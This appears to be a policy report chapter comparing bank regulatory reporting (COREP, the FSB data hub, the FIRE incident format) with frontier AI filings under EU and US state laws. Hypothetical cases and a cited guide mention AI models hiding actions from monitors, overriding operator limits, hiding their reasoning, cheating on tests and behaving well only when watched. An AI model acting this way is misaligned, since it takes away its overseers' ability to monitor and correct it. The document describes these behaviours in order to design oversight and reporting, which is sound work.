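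If a French bank's American subsidiary has made a mortgage loan and the borrower is 100 days behind, the group reports the loan as in default in its European COREP return. The loan also goes into the subsidiary's Call Report and, if the American business is large enough, into an FR Y-9C, both of which use American categories and accounting. Under the American rules for banks' own models, the borrower would not have defaulted yet.

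Accounting rules also affect capital, the numerator of the ratio. For the five-year loan in the previous section, the American standard required a reserve of 25 on the first day, and the international standard required 5. A larger reserve lowers profit and therefore capital, before the two supervisors weigh the risk. A common return would need either a common rule for these items or a column for each version.

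The EU replaced its members' separate returns with a single form. Its supervisors first agreed on COREP as a voluntary model, which countries modified, and EU law made the single form compulsory in 2014. No comparable authority exists over both the EU and the United States. The Basel Committee collects data from more than 100 banks twice a year on its own forms, and supervisors now share confidential data on the largest banks, but both are in addition to the national returns.

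New rules also lead to new reporting requirements in individual countries. When the American agencies proposed their version of the final Basel III rules in March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed changes to its data collections to match, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame reproposal*.

### Where the final rules stood at the end of 2026

The EU was the first of the three to apply most of the final package, from January 2025. Its output floor began at 50% and reaches 72.5% in 2030, so it will not affect the bank with a model result of 60 until it passes 60%. The new trading rules had not yet taken effect when the EBA published its results in June 2026. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority has set 1 January 2027 as the start date for most of its version, with a floor that also reaches 72.5% in 2030.

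The United States is last. Regulators proposed rules in 2023, then withdrew them for revision after what Debevoise (2026) calls significant backlash. On 19 March 2026 they published three new proposals (Federal Reserve, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*, 2026) and took comments until 18 June. The OCC, one of the three agencies, expects the package to reduce large banks' requirements modestly (OCC, 2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

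The American version differs from the European one in how far it lets banks use their own models. For banks with at least $700 billion in assets, it would replace the two parallel calculations with a single standardised one, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). If the Federal Reserve adopts it in that form, the largest American banks will take the risk weight of a company loan from the regulators' rules, while a bank in Paris can still use its own estimate of the default probability, subject to the floor.

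## 2011–2025: Shared data on the largest banks and a shared incident form

The capital returns in the previous section give a supervisor information about its own banks. Before the 2008 crisis there was little consistent information on how the biggest banks of different countries depended on one another, so a government with a failing bank could hardly tell which foreign banks the failure would hurt. In 2009 the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to close this gap, in consultation with the International Monetary Fund. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities and standard-setters but, like the Basel Committee, cannot make binding rules.

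The FSB proposed a common data template for globally systemic banks in *Understanding Financial Linkages* (October 2011). These are banks whose failure could damage the financial system well beyond their own country, and the FSB lists about 30 of them. The Basel Committee reviews the 75 largest banks and scores them on size, complexity, cross-border business, links to other institutions and how hard they would be to replace.

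Reporting began in March 2013, according to FSB (2013), and grew in stages.

| Start | What each bank reports | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Its 50 largest credit exposures to single counterparties, and its total claims by country and sector | Bank supervisors in the home countries |
| 2014–15 | Its largest providers of funding, in two lists of 20 | Home authorities that watch over the financial system as a whole |
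| 2019–21 | Its balance sheet, divided by instrument, currency, maturity, and the counterparty's country and sector | International financial institutions, in aggregate only |

A bank files with its home authority, which checks the data and passes them to the International Data Hub. The hub is at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, an institution that serves central banks. The hub's staff combine the data and regularly send standard reports to the participating authorities, which cannot access the database directly. An authority that wants more than these reports needs the written consent of the home authorities, as Tracy (2016) explains in *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation*.

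Three banks in different countries might each have lent $4 billion to the same investment fund. Each supervisor, looking only at its own bank, would see a large but manageable loan. The hub's report to supervisors would show the $12 billion total and name the three lenders. The supervisors could then ask their banks about the collateral for these loans before the fund gets into trouble.

### The terms of sharing

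A memorandum of understanding called the Multilateral Framework governs the data sharing. Bank supervisors and central banks from eleven jurisdictions had signed it by 2016. Before joining, the authorities assessed one another's confidentiality rules. They may use the data only for specified purposes such as supervision, and those that receive bank-level data also contribute it. A group of senior supervisors oversees the arrangement and decides on any changes.

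Membership doesn't match the list of systemic banks. In 2017, China had banks on the list but did not take part, while Canada took part without having any, according to *International Sharing of Granular Data on Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (Tissot, Piazza and Bese Goksu, 2017). A few banks that matter mainly in their own countries also report data.

The data are kept strictly secret because they could move markets. They also identify companies and funds that borrow from the banks but are not overseen by any of the participating authorities. National rules differ too. Tissot and Bese Goksu note in *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects* that the United States already published much of the country-by-country data that other members kept confidential. According to the BIS, international institutions receive occasional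 special reports, but only in aggregate and only if all the home authorities agree. Aggregation hides less when so few banks report. If a country has two banks in the scheme, either could subtract its own figure from the national total to learn the other's.

In the American version of the third stage, eight banks file a report every quarter, within 50 days of the quarter's end or 65 at the end of the year. The Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data* (2025) estimates that each filing takes 579 hours, including 478 for one table that breaks positions down by country. The total for all eight banks is 18,528 hours and about $1.3 million a year. The Federal Reserve based these estimates on an existing form of similar complexity. It publishes none of the data the banks submit.

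The form replaced none of the existing American returns. Tracy, who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argued that one detailed return would spare banks some one-off requests from regulators. That is plausible, but the Federal Reserve's estimate includes only the hours the form adds.

The template has banks report derivatives gross, which avoids a difference between accounting standards. If a bank is owed 100 on some derivatives with a trading partner and owes 90 on others, US GAAP will often let it show a net 10, while IFRS usually requires it to show both amounts. Gross reporting makes the template figures comparable even though the published balance sheets are not. This works only where banks still have the figures from before either standard's rules are applied. It would not help with loan losses, because the two standards require different estimates.

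It is unclear how much the shared data have improved supervision. The Federal Reserve says that they provide "significant value", and the IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022) reports that German authorities use them, among several other sources, to monitor risks in the banking system. Both accounts come from bodies that helped to build the scheme. In his 2016 slides, Tracy answered the question of whether the data would change supervision with "Hard to say", though he believed they would.

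### A common form for incidents

The template gave supervisors information they had never had. The FSB's next common form covered information that authorities were already collecting under rules they had developed independently. A bank usually has to tell its regulators when its systems fail or hackers break in. Because the rules differed, a bank active in several countries had to describe one event on several forms when its staff were busiest.

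The form took about four years to develop. Finextra's *FSB consults on a common format for reporting of operational incidents* traces it from a 2021 report on how cyber reporting might converge, through a first concept in April 2023, to a public consultation in October 2024. The consultation drew 16 responses, according to FSB's *Summary of document history* (2025). Companies and authorities designed the form together, much as they had in ICH, and tested it on different kinds of incident. FSB published the final version, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025), on 15 April 2025. It covers operational failures of all kinds as well as cyberattacks, and any financial institution can use it.

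FIRE has 87 items in four blocks, plus a short header:

- Reporting details: who is reporting, to which authorities, and whom to call.
- Incident details: what happened, when, how the bank found out and what it has done since.
- Impact assessment: how serious the incident is, and which services and customers it affects.
- Incident closure: the causes, the lessons and the planned repairs.

The FSB classes 39 of the 87 as optional, so each authority chooses whether to require them. The rest become essential as the facts emerge. A report can be initial, intermediate or final, and *FIRE Field Reference*, an unofficial index of the items, lists 19 essential items for the initial report, 33 for the intermediate and 48 for the final. The FSB kept the initial report short because the bank doesn't yet know much and its staff should be restoring the service.

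For the same reason, the format records what happened separately from why it happened. Many existing forms mix the two, listing "phishing" alongside "data breach", although phishing is a method and a data breach is an event. In FIRE, the incident type comes from a list of five events, while the cause goes in the last block and is essential only in the final report. The bank may give its own severity rating, but it must also place the incident on a common six-step scale that depends largely on how far up the organisation the response has gone. "Medium", for example, means that the bank has invoked its crisis arrangements.

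### One outage, three countries

At 9:00 on a Tuesday, a faulty software update shuts down the payment app of a bank with branches in three countries. Two million customers cannot make payments for ten hours. The three authorities in this invented case have different rules:

- Authority A requires a report within four hours if a critical service fails.
- Authority B requires one within a day, once an outage has lasted eight hours.
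- Authority C requires one only if losses exceed $1 million.

With separate forms, the bank's staff have to classify the outage three times. B may require a cause on the first day, before anyone has ruled out an attack. If the bank ticks "cyberattack" and finds the faulty update the next morning, it has to correct B's form, and perhaps explain why it differed from A's. C may rate severity from 1 to 3 and A from 1 to 5. By the end, the bank has filed eight reports, three each to A and B and two to C.

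If all three authorities accept FIRE, the week goes differently:

1. On Tuesday at 12:30 the bank sends A an initial report, which says that the app is down, that the incident is open and that its severity is medium. It leaves the cause blank.
2. At 17:30, after the outage has passed eight hours, the bank sends an initial report to B. It can reuse the text it wrote for A, and it can list A as an earlier recipient.
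3. On Wednesday, with the app working again, it sends one intermediate report to A and B together. This one gives the type (business disruption), ten hours of downtime and two million affected customers.
4. On Friday, refunds pass $1 million, and C's rule applies. Because the incident is already resolved, C's first report has to contain everything an intermediate report would.
5. A month later, after its internal review, the bank sends one final report to all three. It names the update as the root cause and gives a date by which the bank will test updates on a small group of customers first.

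The bank now sends five messages on one form instead of eight reports on three. It probably saves more work by classifying the outage only once and not having to reconcile three versions than by sending fewer messages.

The authorities' rules still differ, and FIRE has fields to record the differences. In one field the bank pairs each authority with the rule that triggered the report, so C's entry would read "financial". In another it lists the authorities that define the app as a critical service, and A may be the only one. The bank can address one message to several authorities only when they are all at the same stage. If C wanted its final report within two weeks, the bank would have to send it separately.

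Authorities can also pass reports on. If A has an agreement with a fourth authority, it can forward the intermediate report to that authority with its own name in the sender field. The FSB expects A to have a way of telling the bank that it has done so. The FSB also published a machine-readable version of the form, so software can reject impossible entries such as a final report on an incident that is still open.

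### What the FSB left to each authority

The FSB did not try to agree on when a bank must report, how fast, or what it must do about the incident. It collects no reports itself, and FIRE places no duty on any company until an authority adopts it. Penalties for late or false reports therefore come from each country's own law. If the bank had missed A's four-hour deadline, reporting to B on time would not have helped it. The same would apply to AI companies if states adopted a common incident form but kept their own deadlines.

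Authorities also keep some control over the contents. They can make any optional item compulsory, even in the first report, though the FSB warns them against overloading banks at the start of an incident. They can rename fields to suit local language as long as the meaning stays the same. An authority that wants to align fully, however, may not add items of its own. This is stricter than the drug dossier, which has a section for regional extras. The authority can still ask for local detail within the 87 items, because the incident description is free text of up to 65,535 characters, and the FSB says it can serve as a "catch-all" for an authority's particular requirements.

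The saving in the example depends on all three authorities taking part. If only A adopts FIRE, the bank fills in FIRE for A and the old forms for B and C, much as drug companies may have to keep two dossier structures while regulators change over at different speeds. The FSB suggests that banks could still use FIRE as a master copy for filling in other authorities' forms. That would keep the facts consistent, but staff would have to translate them into each form's categories.

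FSB (2025) says that FIRE reduces the burden on companies that report in several jurisdictions, but this is a forecast until authorities use it, and it is unclear how many do. BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), a summary published ten months after the final version, describes tools that support adoption but names no authority that has adopted the format. This is weak evidence that none has, because a short summary need not list adopters, and an authority can use some of the fields and definitions without adopting the whole format. The FSB plans a workshop with companies and authorities in 2027 to compare experiences and decide whether the form needs changing.

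## 2025–2026: Four frontier AI filings compared

Frontier AI developers face the same problem that FIRE was designed to ease for banks. If a model causes harm, the developer may have to report it to authorities in four places, on different forms and with different deadlines. Much of its other safety paperwork overlaps in the same way.

The EU's requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models. California's are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York and Illinois built on that text. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and Illinois enacted its law on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

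The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the states'. Most of the states' duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but smaller developers above the states' computing threshold must still report incidents and publish a short report on each model, listing its release date, languages and intended uses.

In the table, "release" means making a model available to outside users.

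| Filing | Regime | Recipient and status | Trigger and deadline | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | EU | AI Office, in full; public summary only where necessary | Final at least two weeks before release and within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model; to the AI Office within five business days after that | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines the framework |
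| Safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Public, with redactions | In force since 2026 in California, from 2027 in New York and 2028 in Illinois | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Model report | EU | AI Office, in full; public summary only where necessary | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | When the case for release weakens; at least every six months for the most capable models |
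| Model report | California, New York, Illinois | Public, with redactions | By release of a new or substantially modified model | With each substantial modification |
| Internal-use report | EU | None; the model report covers some of this | None | None |
| Internal-use report | California, New York, Illinois | State office, confidential | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Written updates as appropriate |
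| Incident report | EU | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities; confidential | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Incident report | California | Office of Emergency Services, confidential | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | Optional |
| Incident report | New York, Illinois | State office (in Illinois also the Attorney General), confidential | 72 hours; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | Optional |
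| Outside audit | EU, California, New York | None | None | None |
| Outside audit | Illinois | Public summary and redacted report; redacted copy to the state | Yearly from 2028; published within 30 days of receipt | Next yearly audit |
| Registration | EU | Notice of the model to the Commission | When the AI Act's conditions for the most advanced models apply | None in the Code |
| Registration | California | None | None | None |
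| Registration | New York, Illinois | State office; Illinois publishes a list of names | By 1 January 2027 | Every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois, and after a change of owner or other material change |

From January 2027, model reports in Illinois have to summarise the risk assessments that a developer made under its safety framework, but the state does not require a framework until 2028. In practice, a developer will use the framework it already publishes for California.

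### The full report and the public report

The developer must give the AI Office the whole model report, except for anything national security laws require it to withhold. It publishes a shorter version if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out commercially sensitive material.

In the states, the model report is public from the start. The developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state. California officials who read the report on the developer's website therefore see the same version as the public.

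Suppose that, in the virus test from the first section, the model completes 60 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks with its refusals switched off and 4 with them on, while trained biologists complete 45. The EU report has to give these scores and describe the tasks, the scoring and the methods testers used to bring out the model's full ability. It also has to include at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The state report needs only a summary of the assessment and its results, perhaps a sentence or two saying that the model crossed the developer's threshold for biological risk and that the developer applied the safeguards its framework prescribes. Publishing the EU version unchanged would be unwise because the samples might contain usable instructions.

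The EU requires some content that the states do not. The model report must explain why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and name the conditions under which that justification would fail. Two other requirements cover plans that few companies would want competitors to read. The model report must describe how the developer intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including by using other AI models, and the framework must estimate when the developer expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far.

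The two kinds of report also have different rules for updates. If outside researchers find a way of prompting the model four months after release that raises its virus score from 60 to 80, the states require no new report because the developer has not changed the model, but the Code requires an update because a better testing method has undermined the earlier assessment. The developer also has some control over when the states require a new report, since its own framework explains how it decides that a modification is substantial.

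Filings about framework changes are easier to align. If a developer's board approves a new threshold for virus risk on 1 June 2027, the developer must give the AI Office the revised text by 8 June and publish it by 1 July. The EU asks for a log of how and why the framework changed, and the states ask for a justification, so one well-written page could serve as both.

Using one framework in every jurisdiction carries a legal risk, however. California, New York and Illinois can all fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The limit is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. The Code requires measurable risk tiers for the EU, and if a developer publishes the same tiers in the United States, a state can enforce each commitment tied to them. The developer therefore has a reason to word its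 public framework more loosely than the one it sends to the EU, although New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" limits how loose the wording can be.

### Manipulation and other unequal risks

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks. Three of them, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, largely overlap with those in the state laws. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the European Commission defines as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers.

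For each named risk, the developer has to write scenarios, run evaluations, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and set measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For manipulation, it might run a test that no state law requires, asking 1,000 volunteers for their views on a tax proposal, having half of them talk to the model and half to a trained campaigner, and counting how many in each group change their minds.

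The developer could publish the result in the same system card it uses for the states. But the state bans on misleading statements cover only catastrophic risk and the developer's own framework. If the developer played down the model's persuasive power, a state could probably act only if the framework included commitments about persuasion.

The state lists include a category that the EU's Code lacks, in which a model acting without meaningful human supervision does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A developer following the Code would probably treat many of these cases as loss of control. The Code also requires developers to look beyond its four named risks, for example at threats to public health or fundamental rights.

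The state definitions exclude some risks that the Code does not exclude outright. A model that repeats instructions available in a textbook poses no catastrophic risk under the state definitions, because the reader could have found substantially the same information without the model. Under the Code, the developer collects information about what is already available and uses it to estimate the risk. The developer might reach the same conclusion, but it would have to show its reasoning.

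### What counts as an incident

The Code's incident categories depend mostly on the harm done, while the states' also depend on what the model did. Three hypothetical cases show how much the two sets can differ.

- Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt. The developer has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach. It owes the states nothing, because they count the theft of weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury.
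- A user dies after following a model's confident but wrong medical advice. The EU deadline is ten days. The states again require no report, since the model did not escape anyone's control and one death is far below their threshold for catastrophic risk.
- A model working inside the company conceals its actions from the developer's monitoring system and does no damage. This is a reportable incident in all three states if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU has no deadline for it unless it also amounts to a serious breach or causes one of the listed harms.

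California's act contains two definitions. Stolen model weights count for incident reports only if someone dies or is injured, while under the act's whistleblower protections, property damage also qualifies.

The third case also shows why the internal-use reports matter. The states require developers to submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. If a developer uses a new model in-house from January to September and then releases it, each state office would expect three summaries before the release. The AI Office receives the model report only around the release. That report describes how the company has used the model to develop, oversee and test other models, so the AI Office gets much of the same evidence, but up to nine months later. The AI Office already holds the developer's framework, which should cover models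 the developer is using, but only in general terms.

Even the quarterly reporting schedule can vary. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing. New York's office has to agree to the change, and the Illinois General Assembly's text also mentions the agency's agreement. A company that wanted to report every four months would need agreement from two offices and would have to notify a third.

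### One incident, four sets of deadlines

Suppose on Monday 1 March 2027 an AI agent at a water plant in Belgium overrides the limits its operator set and runs three pumps until they are beyond repair. Forty thousand homes lose water, and a technician breaks an arm. The model is also used in California, New York and Illinois, whose laws do not require an incident to take place in the state.

The plant calls the developer on Tuesday afternoon. By 10:00 on Wednesday, the developer's logs show that the agent evaded its operator's control. They also show that a plant in California runs the same agent with the same settings and could soon release untreated water. The deadlines, counted in calendar days, are as follows:

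1. Thursday 4 March, 10:00: the developer warns an authority responsible for the Californian plant, such as the county's emergency service. All three states have this 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and one warning to the right authority may satisfy all of them.
2. Thursday 4 March: the developer sends its first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, the Belgian authority. Critical infrastructure has the shortest deadline, two days from when the developer learned that its model was involved. The report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model's part in it. It also has to explain what the developer is doing and what it recommends that the authorities do.
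3. Saturday 6 March, 10:00: reports are due in New York and Illinois, 72 hours after the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred. They give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short plain statement of what happened. New York's form also has to ask whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.
4. Thursday 18 March: California's report is due, 15 days after discovery. It asks for the same few items as New York's, so the developer would do better to send both on the Saturday.
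5. Thursday 1 April: with repairs continuing, the developer sends the AI Office an intermediate report.
6. Friday 11 June: the final EU report is due, 60 days after the developer resolves the incident on 12 April. It contains a root-cause analysis, including the inputs the agent received, the outputs that did the damage and the safeguards that failed.

The two-day deadline applies to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure. The developer might argue that the disruption was reversible because the water came back within a day. The incident would then count as serious harm to health or property, and the first EU report would not be due until 17 March. Relying on this argument would be risky, since the AI Office might consider the damage to the pumps irreversible.

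If the technician had escaped unhurt, the state reports would probably not be due. Loss of control counts only when it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage from losing three pumps and a day of water would be far below the $1 billion threshold. On a literal reading, the 24-hour duty to warn someone about the Californian plant would not apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as incidents, though a responsible developer would give the warning anyway.

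The states' information may also become outdated. If the developer finds in May that a software update caused the fault, and not the model's own behaviour, it will explain this in its final EU report. Amended reports are optional in the states, so their offices could be left with the account written in the first three days.

### What the Illinois audit checks

Levi and colleagues describe Illinois as the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. METR considers this a procedural audit because the law does not direct the auditor to assess whether a model is safe.

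If the developer's framework promises a virus test before every release, with the model's refusals switched off, the auditor can check that the test took place, that the people named in the framework considered the result and that the developer published a summary. The auditor has no duty to find out whether the test was too easy to reveal anything. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass more easily than one that promised more and missed a step.

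The audit may still go deeper than a checklist. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety, see unredacted versions of everything the developer published, assess its internal controls in detail and recommend improvements. An expert who noticed a worthless test while checking the controls would be free to mention it.

Incident reports appear to fall outside the audit, which covers only the section of the bill on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. The state receives only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and the bill allows redactions even when officials ask to see more.

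The closest EU equivalent examines the model itself. Under the Code, independent evaluators normally test a model's dangerous capabilities before release, and any available reports from them go into the model report. If no outside evaluator took part, the developer has to justify that. Neither the EU evaluation nor the Illinois audit can replace the other, because an evaluator might correctly find that a model is unusually good at designing viruses while an auditor correctly finds that the developer followed every step of its framework.

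### What a developer would write again

The next table sorts the six filings by how much a developer would have to add to its California version. Where California has no such filing, the baseline is that of the first state that has one.

| Filing | For another state | For the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Same content, in New York's more detailed version | Same evidence in another form, with new content on manipulation and forecasts |
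| Model report | Same content | Same evidence in another form, with new content on manipulation, acceptability and future plans |
| Internal-use report | Same content | Same evidence in another form, inside the model report |
| Incident report | Same content | Same evidence in another form, with new content on causes |
| Outside audit | New content, in Illinois only | New content, since the evaluators test the model |
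| Registration | Same content in New York and Illinois | New content, since the notice concerns a model and not a company |

A few of these entries involve extra work that isn't clear from their labels. Illinois requires the risk summaries in a model report to be machine-readable, so a developer that publishes a system card as a long PDF may need to produce a second file with the same text. The bill does not specify a format.

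To register in New York or Illinois, a developer names itself, its offices, three contacts and its owners, and pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. These requirements have little to do with safety. A privately held developer has to list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. AI companies raise money often, and a new investor with a stake that large would probably be a material change, which would require a new statement in both states. In Illinois, missing or uncorrected information can cost $1,000 a day.

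For incident reports, "same content" applies to the form, not to the decision whether to send it. Once a developer decides that an event meets the states' shared definition, it can write one statement for all three states. It has to decide separately whether to report each event to the EU, because the outcome may differ, as with the stolen weights.

### Practice up to December 2026

The laws are too new to have produced much public evidence. In the EU, the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, according to METR. Its files and any questions it puts to developers are confidential. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of each model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years and provide them on request.

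The AI Office's staffing limits how closely it can read the filings it receives. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed the threshold.

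In California, the frameworks and model reports are public, and the main developers were publishing similar documents before the law required it. The Legislature acknowledged this in the act but found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many the state has received.

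New York's law does not take effect until January, so its registration portal and the AI enforcement unit its Attorney General set up in November cannot produce results yet. Illinois's first audits are more than a year away. No federal law had replaced any of these filings by late November 2026.

The first official incident figures should come from California. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised information on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029.

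## 2025–2026: Attempts at a common AI reporting format

The four regimes have no common form, but several groups have drafted parts of one. The broadest attempt began in May 2023, before any of the laws took effect, when the G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process. It produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The G7 later asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor whether companies followed the code. The OECD designed a public questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society groups, tested it in 2024 and opened it in February 2025.

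### The G7 questionnaire

The questionnaire has 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Any organisation that develops or uses advanced AI can answer if it is in an eligible country, and the OECD publishes the answers. Most questions are about how the organisation works, so a completed questionnaire is closer to a safety framework than to a model report.

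By late November 2025, 24 organisations had responded to the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, nine of them Japanese and seven American (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Brookings, 2026). They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NTT and Fujitsu (OECD, 2025), as well as three businesses with fewer than ten employees.

The answers were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one wrote mainly about specific models and ten mixed the two. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can change later. Companies told the OECD that they had not known whether to describe the whole organisation or one system, or whether to answer as a developer or a user of AI. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a summary of the first 19 reports, companies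 that sell to consumers often publish detailed reports on their models, while those that sell to businesses often give the same information to clients in private.

The wording of the questions made this worse. Many took the form "Does your organisation do X?", and Bogen and colleagues found that the answers rarely included figures such as error rates. Suppose two developers test whether their models can help an amateur grow a virus, and one model completes 60 of 100 tasks and the other completes 4. Both developers can truthfully answer that they test for biological risk before release. The largest developers, which had the most to report, sometimes gave the least detail and pointed to documents they had already published.

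Participating companies asked the OECD for drop-down menus and clearer guidance, but were less keen on being ranked. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants and met objections to their proposal for scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues think companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that advised on the questionnaire had filled it in.

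The OECD released a second version on 28 May 2026, with simpler answers and separate questions for model developers, application developers and users. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Neither Anthropic nor Google was on the list when the OECD published it. Separating the roles should make developers' answers easier to compare. But the OECD's main aim was to attract more small companies, and a form simple enough for a school to complete will not cover dangerous capabilities in much detail.

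### One framework for Brussels and Sacramento

A more direct way to cut duplicate work is to write one document that satisfies two laws. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a draft of such a document for safety frameworks. It is written as if by an imaginary developer, and METR put it in the public domain so that any company can copy it. The August 2025 version drew mainly on the EU's Code of Practice. After California passed its law in September, METR revised the text to meet both sets of rules and added a key showing whether each passage comes from the Code, the Californian act or neither. The November version also adds a section on internal-use reports.

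In the example, the developer would run light tests at several points before release, including each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles and before the model gets new tools. It would repeat the full risk assessment at least every six months for its most capable model on the market, with a few exceptions. A developer could send this text to the AI Office and publish it in California.

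Publishing one framework for use everywhere carries a legal risk. The Californian act does not require a test at every doubling, but a large developer that promised one in its published framework and then skipped it could still be fined for breaking that framework.

METR warns that the example may not fully comply with either set of rules, and it does not believe the commitments would reduce risks to acceptable levels. Developers must also fill in parts of the text themselves, such as the reasons for their testing schedule. The August version included one suggested threshold for hacking, a model that succeeds half the time at challenges that take a typical expert eight hours, with a note that the Code does not prescribe it. Developers could therefore use the same headings but set very different thresholds.

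### One internal-use report for three regimes

A common text is more likely for the quarterly summaries of risk from a developer's internal use of its models, because the laws specify so little about what the summaries must contain. In April 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues proposed a single report for California, New York and the EU in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. One of their reasons was that Anthropic had used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it.

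The guide covers two sources of harm: a model that acts against its developer, and an employee or contractor who misuses a model. For each, the developer reports evidence on whether the model or the person has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious damage. The table gives examples.

| Source of harm | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misbehaves | Results on AI research and coding tasks; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unwatched; cases of cheating on tests | Which systems it can change; how many planted attacks the monitors catch |
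| An insider misuses the model | How much more it helps with weapons than public models do | Background checks; past security violations | Who has access, including to versions without safeguards; logging |

The developer then uses this evidence to argue that internal use adds no significant risk beyond that of publicly available models. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from a lack of means to fail first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments from opportunity depend on how well the controls held up in the latest attempt to break them. Motive will probably matter most in the long run. It is hard to measure, however, because some models have behaved well only while they appeared to be under test.

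Suppose a developer reports in April that its monitors catch 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, partly by reading the model's written reasoning. In May it starts using a version that does much of its reasoning in a form people cannot read. The argument in the April report no longer holds, so the guide calls for an updated one within 14 days. If nothing important had changed, the next quarterly report could largely repeat the last one. The quarterly schedule fits the state laws. New York's regulator currently wants the summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review.

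The evidence on insiders would go into a separate confidential annex, because describing how a company vets its staff and watches for theft would help a thief. The states already keep the summaries confidential, so the annex would mainly let a developer publish the rest of the report or show it to more officials. Delaney and colleagues add that developers should consider whether misbehaving AI systems could read what they publish.

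The AI Act does not specify whether it covers models that a company uses only in-house, so the guide relies on the Code, which defines "use" to include use by the developer. The guide also focuses on models riskier than anything the developer has released. California's threshold depends on computing power instead, so a developer would still have to send California a short report on a large but harmless model.

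A bigger obstacle is that the guide describes best practice, which goes well beyond what state laws require. A company that could meet those laws with two pages each quarter would save nothing by adopting it. The guide suits developers that already write long risk reports, such as Anthropic, whose practice Delaney and colleagues drew on.

### Test results, incidents and a channel between states

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, made a narrower proposal. He wanted the AI Office to require a standard summary of each evaluation in every EU model report, and to publish the template before it began enforcing the rules in August 2026. For the virus test, the summary would list:

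- the version of the model and who tested it
- how much access the testers had, from the model's answers alone to its inner workings
- how they tried to bring out its full ability, for example by switching off its refusals
- the statistical methods, the hazards the test covered and its known limitations

A regulator in Tokyo could then use the summary to decide whether the 60 out of 100 was good enough evidence or order a new test. The Code already asks for much of this information, so Christoph's main addition is a fixed place for each item. Without a shared format, he expects every country to design its own template and developers to prepare five different packages.

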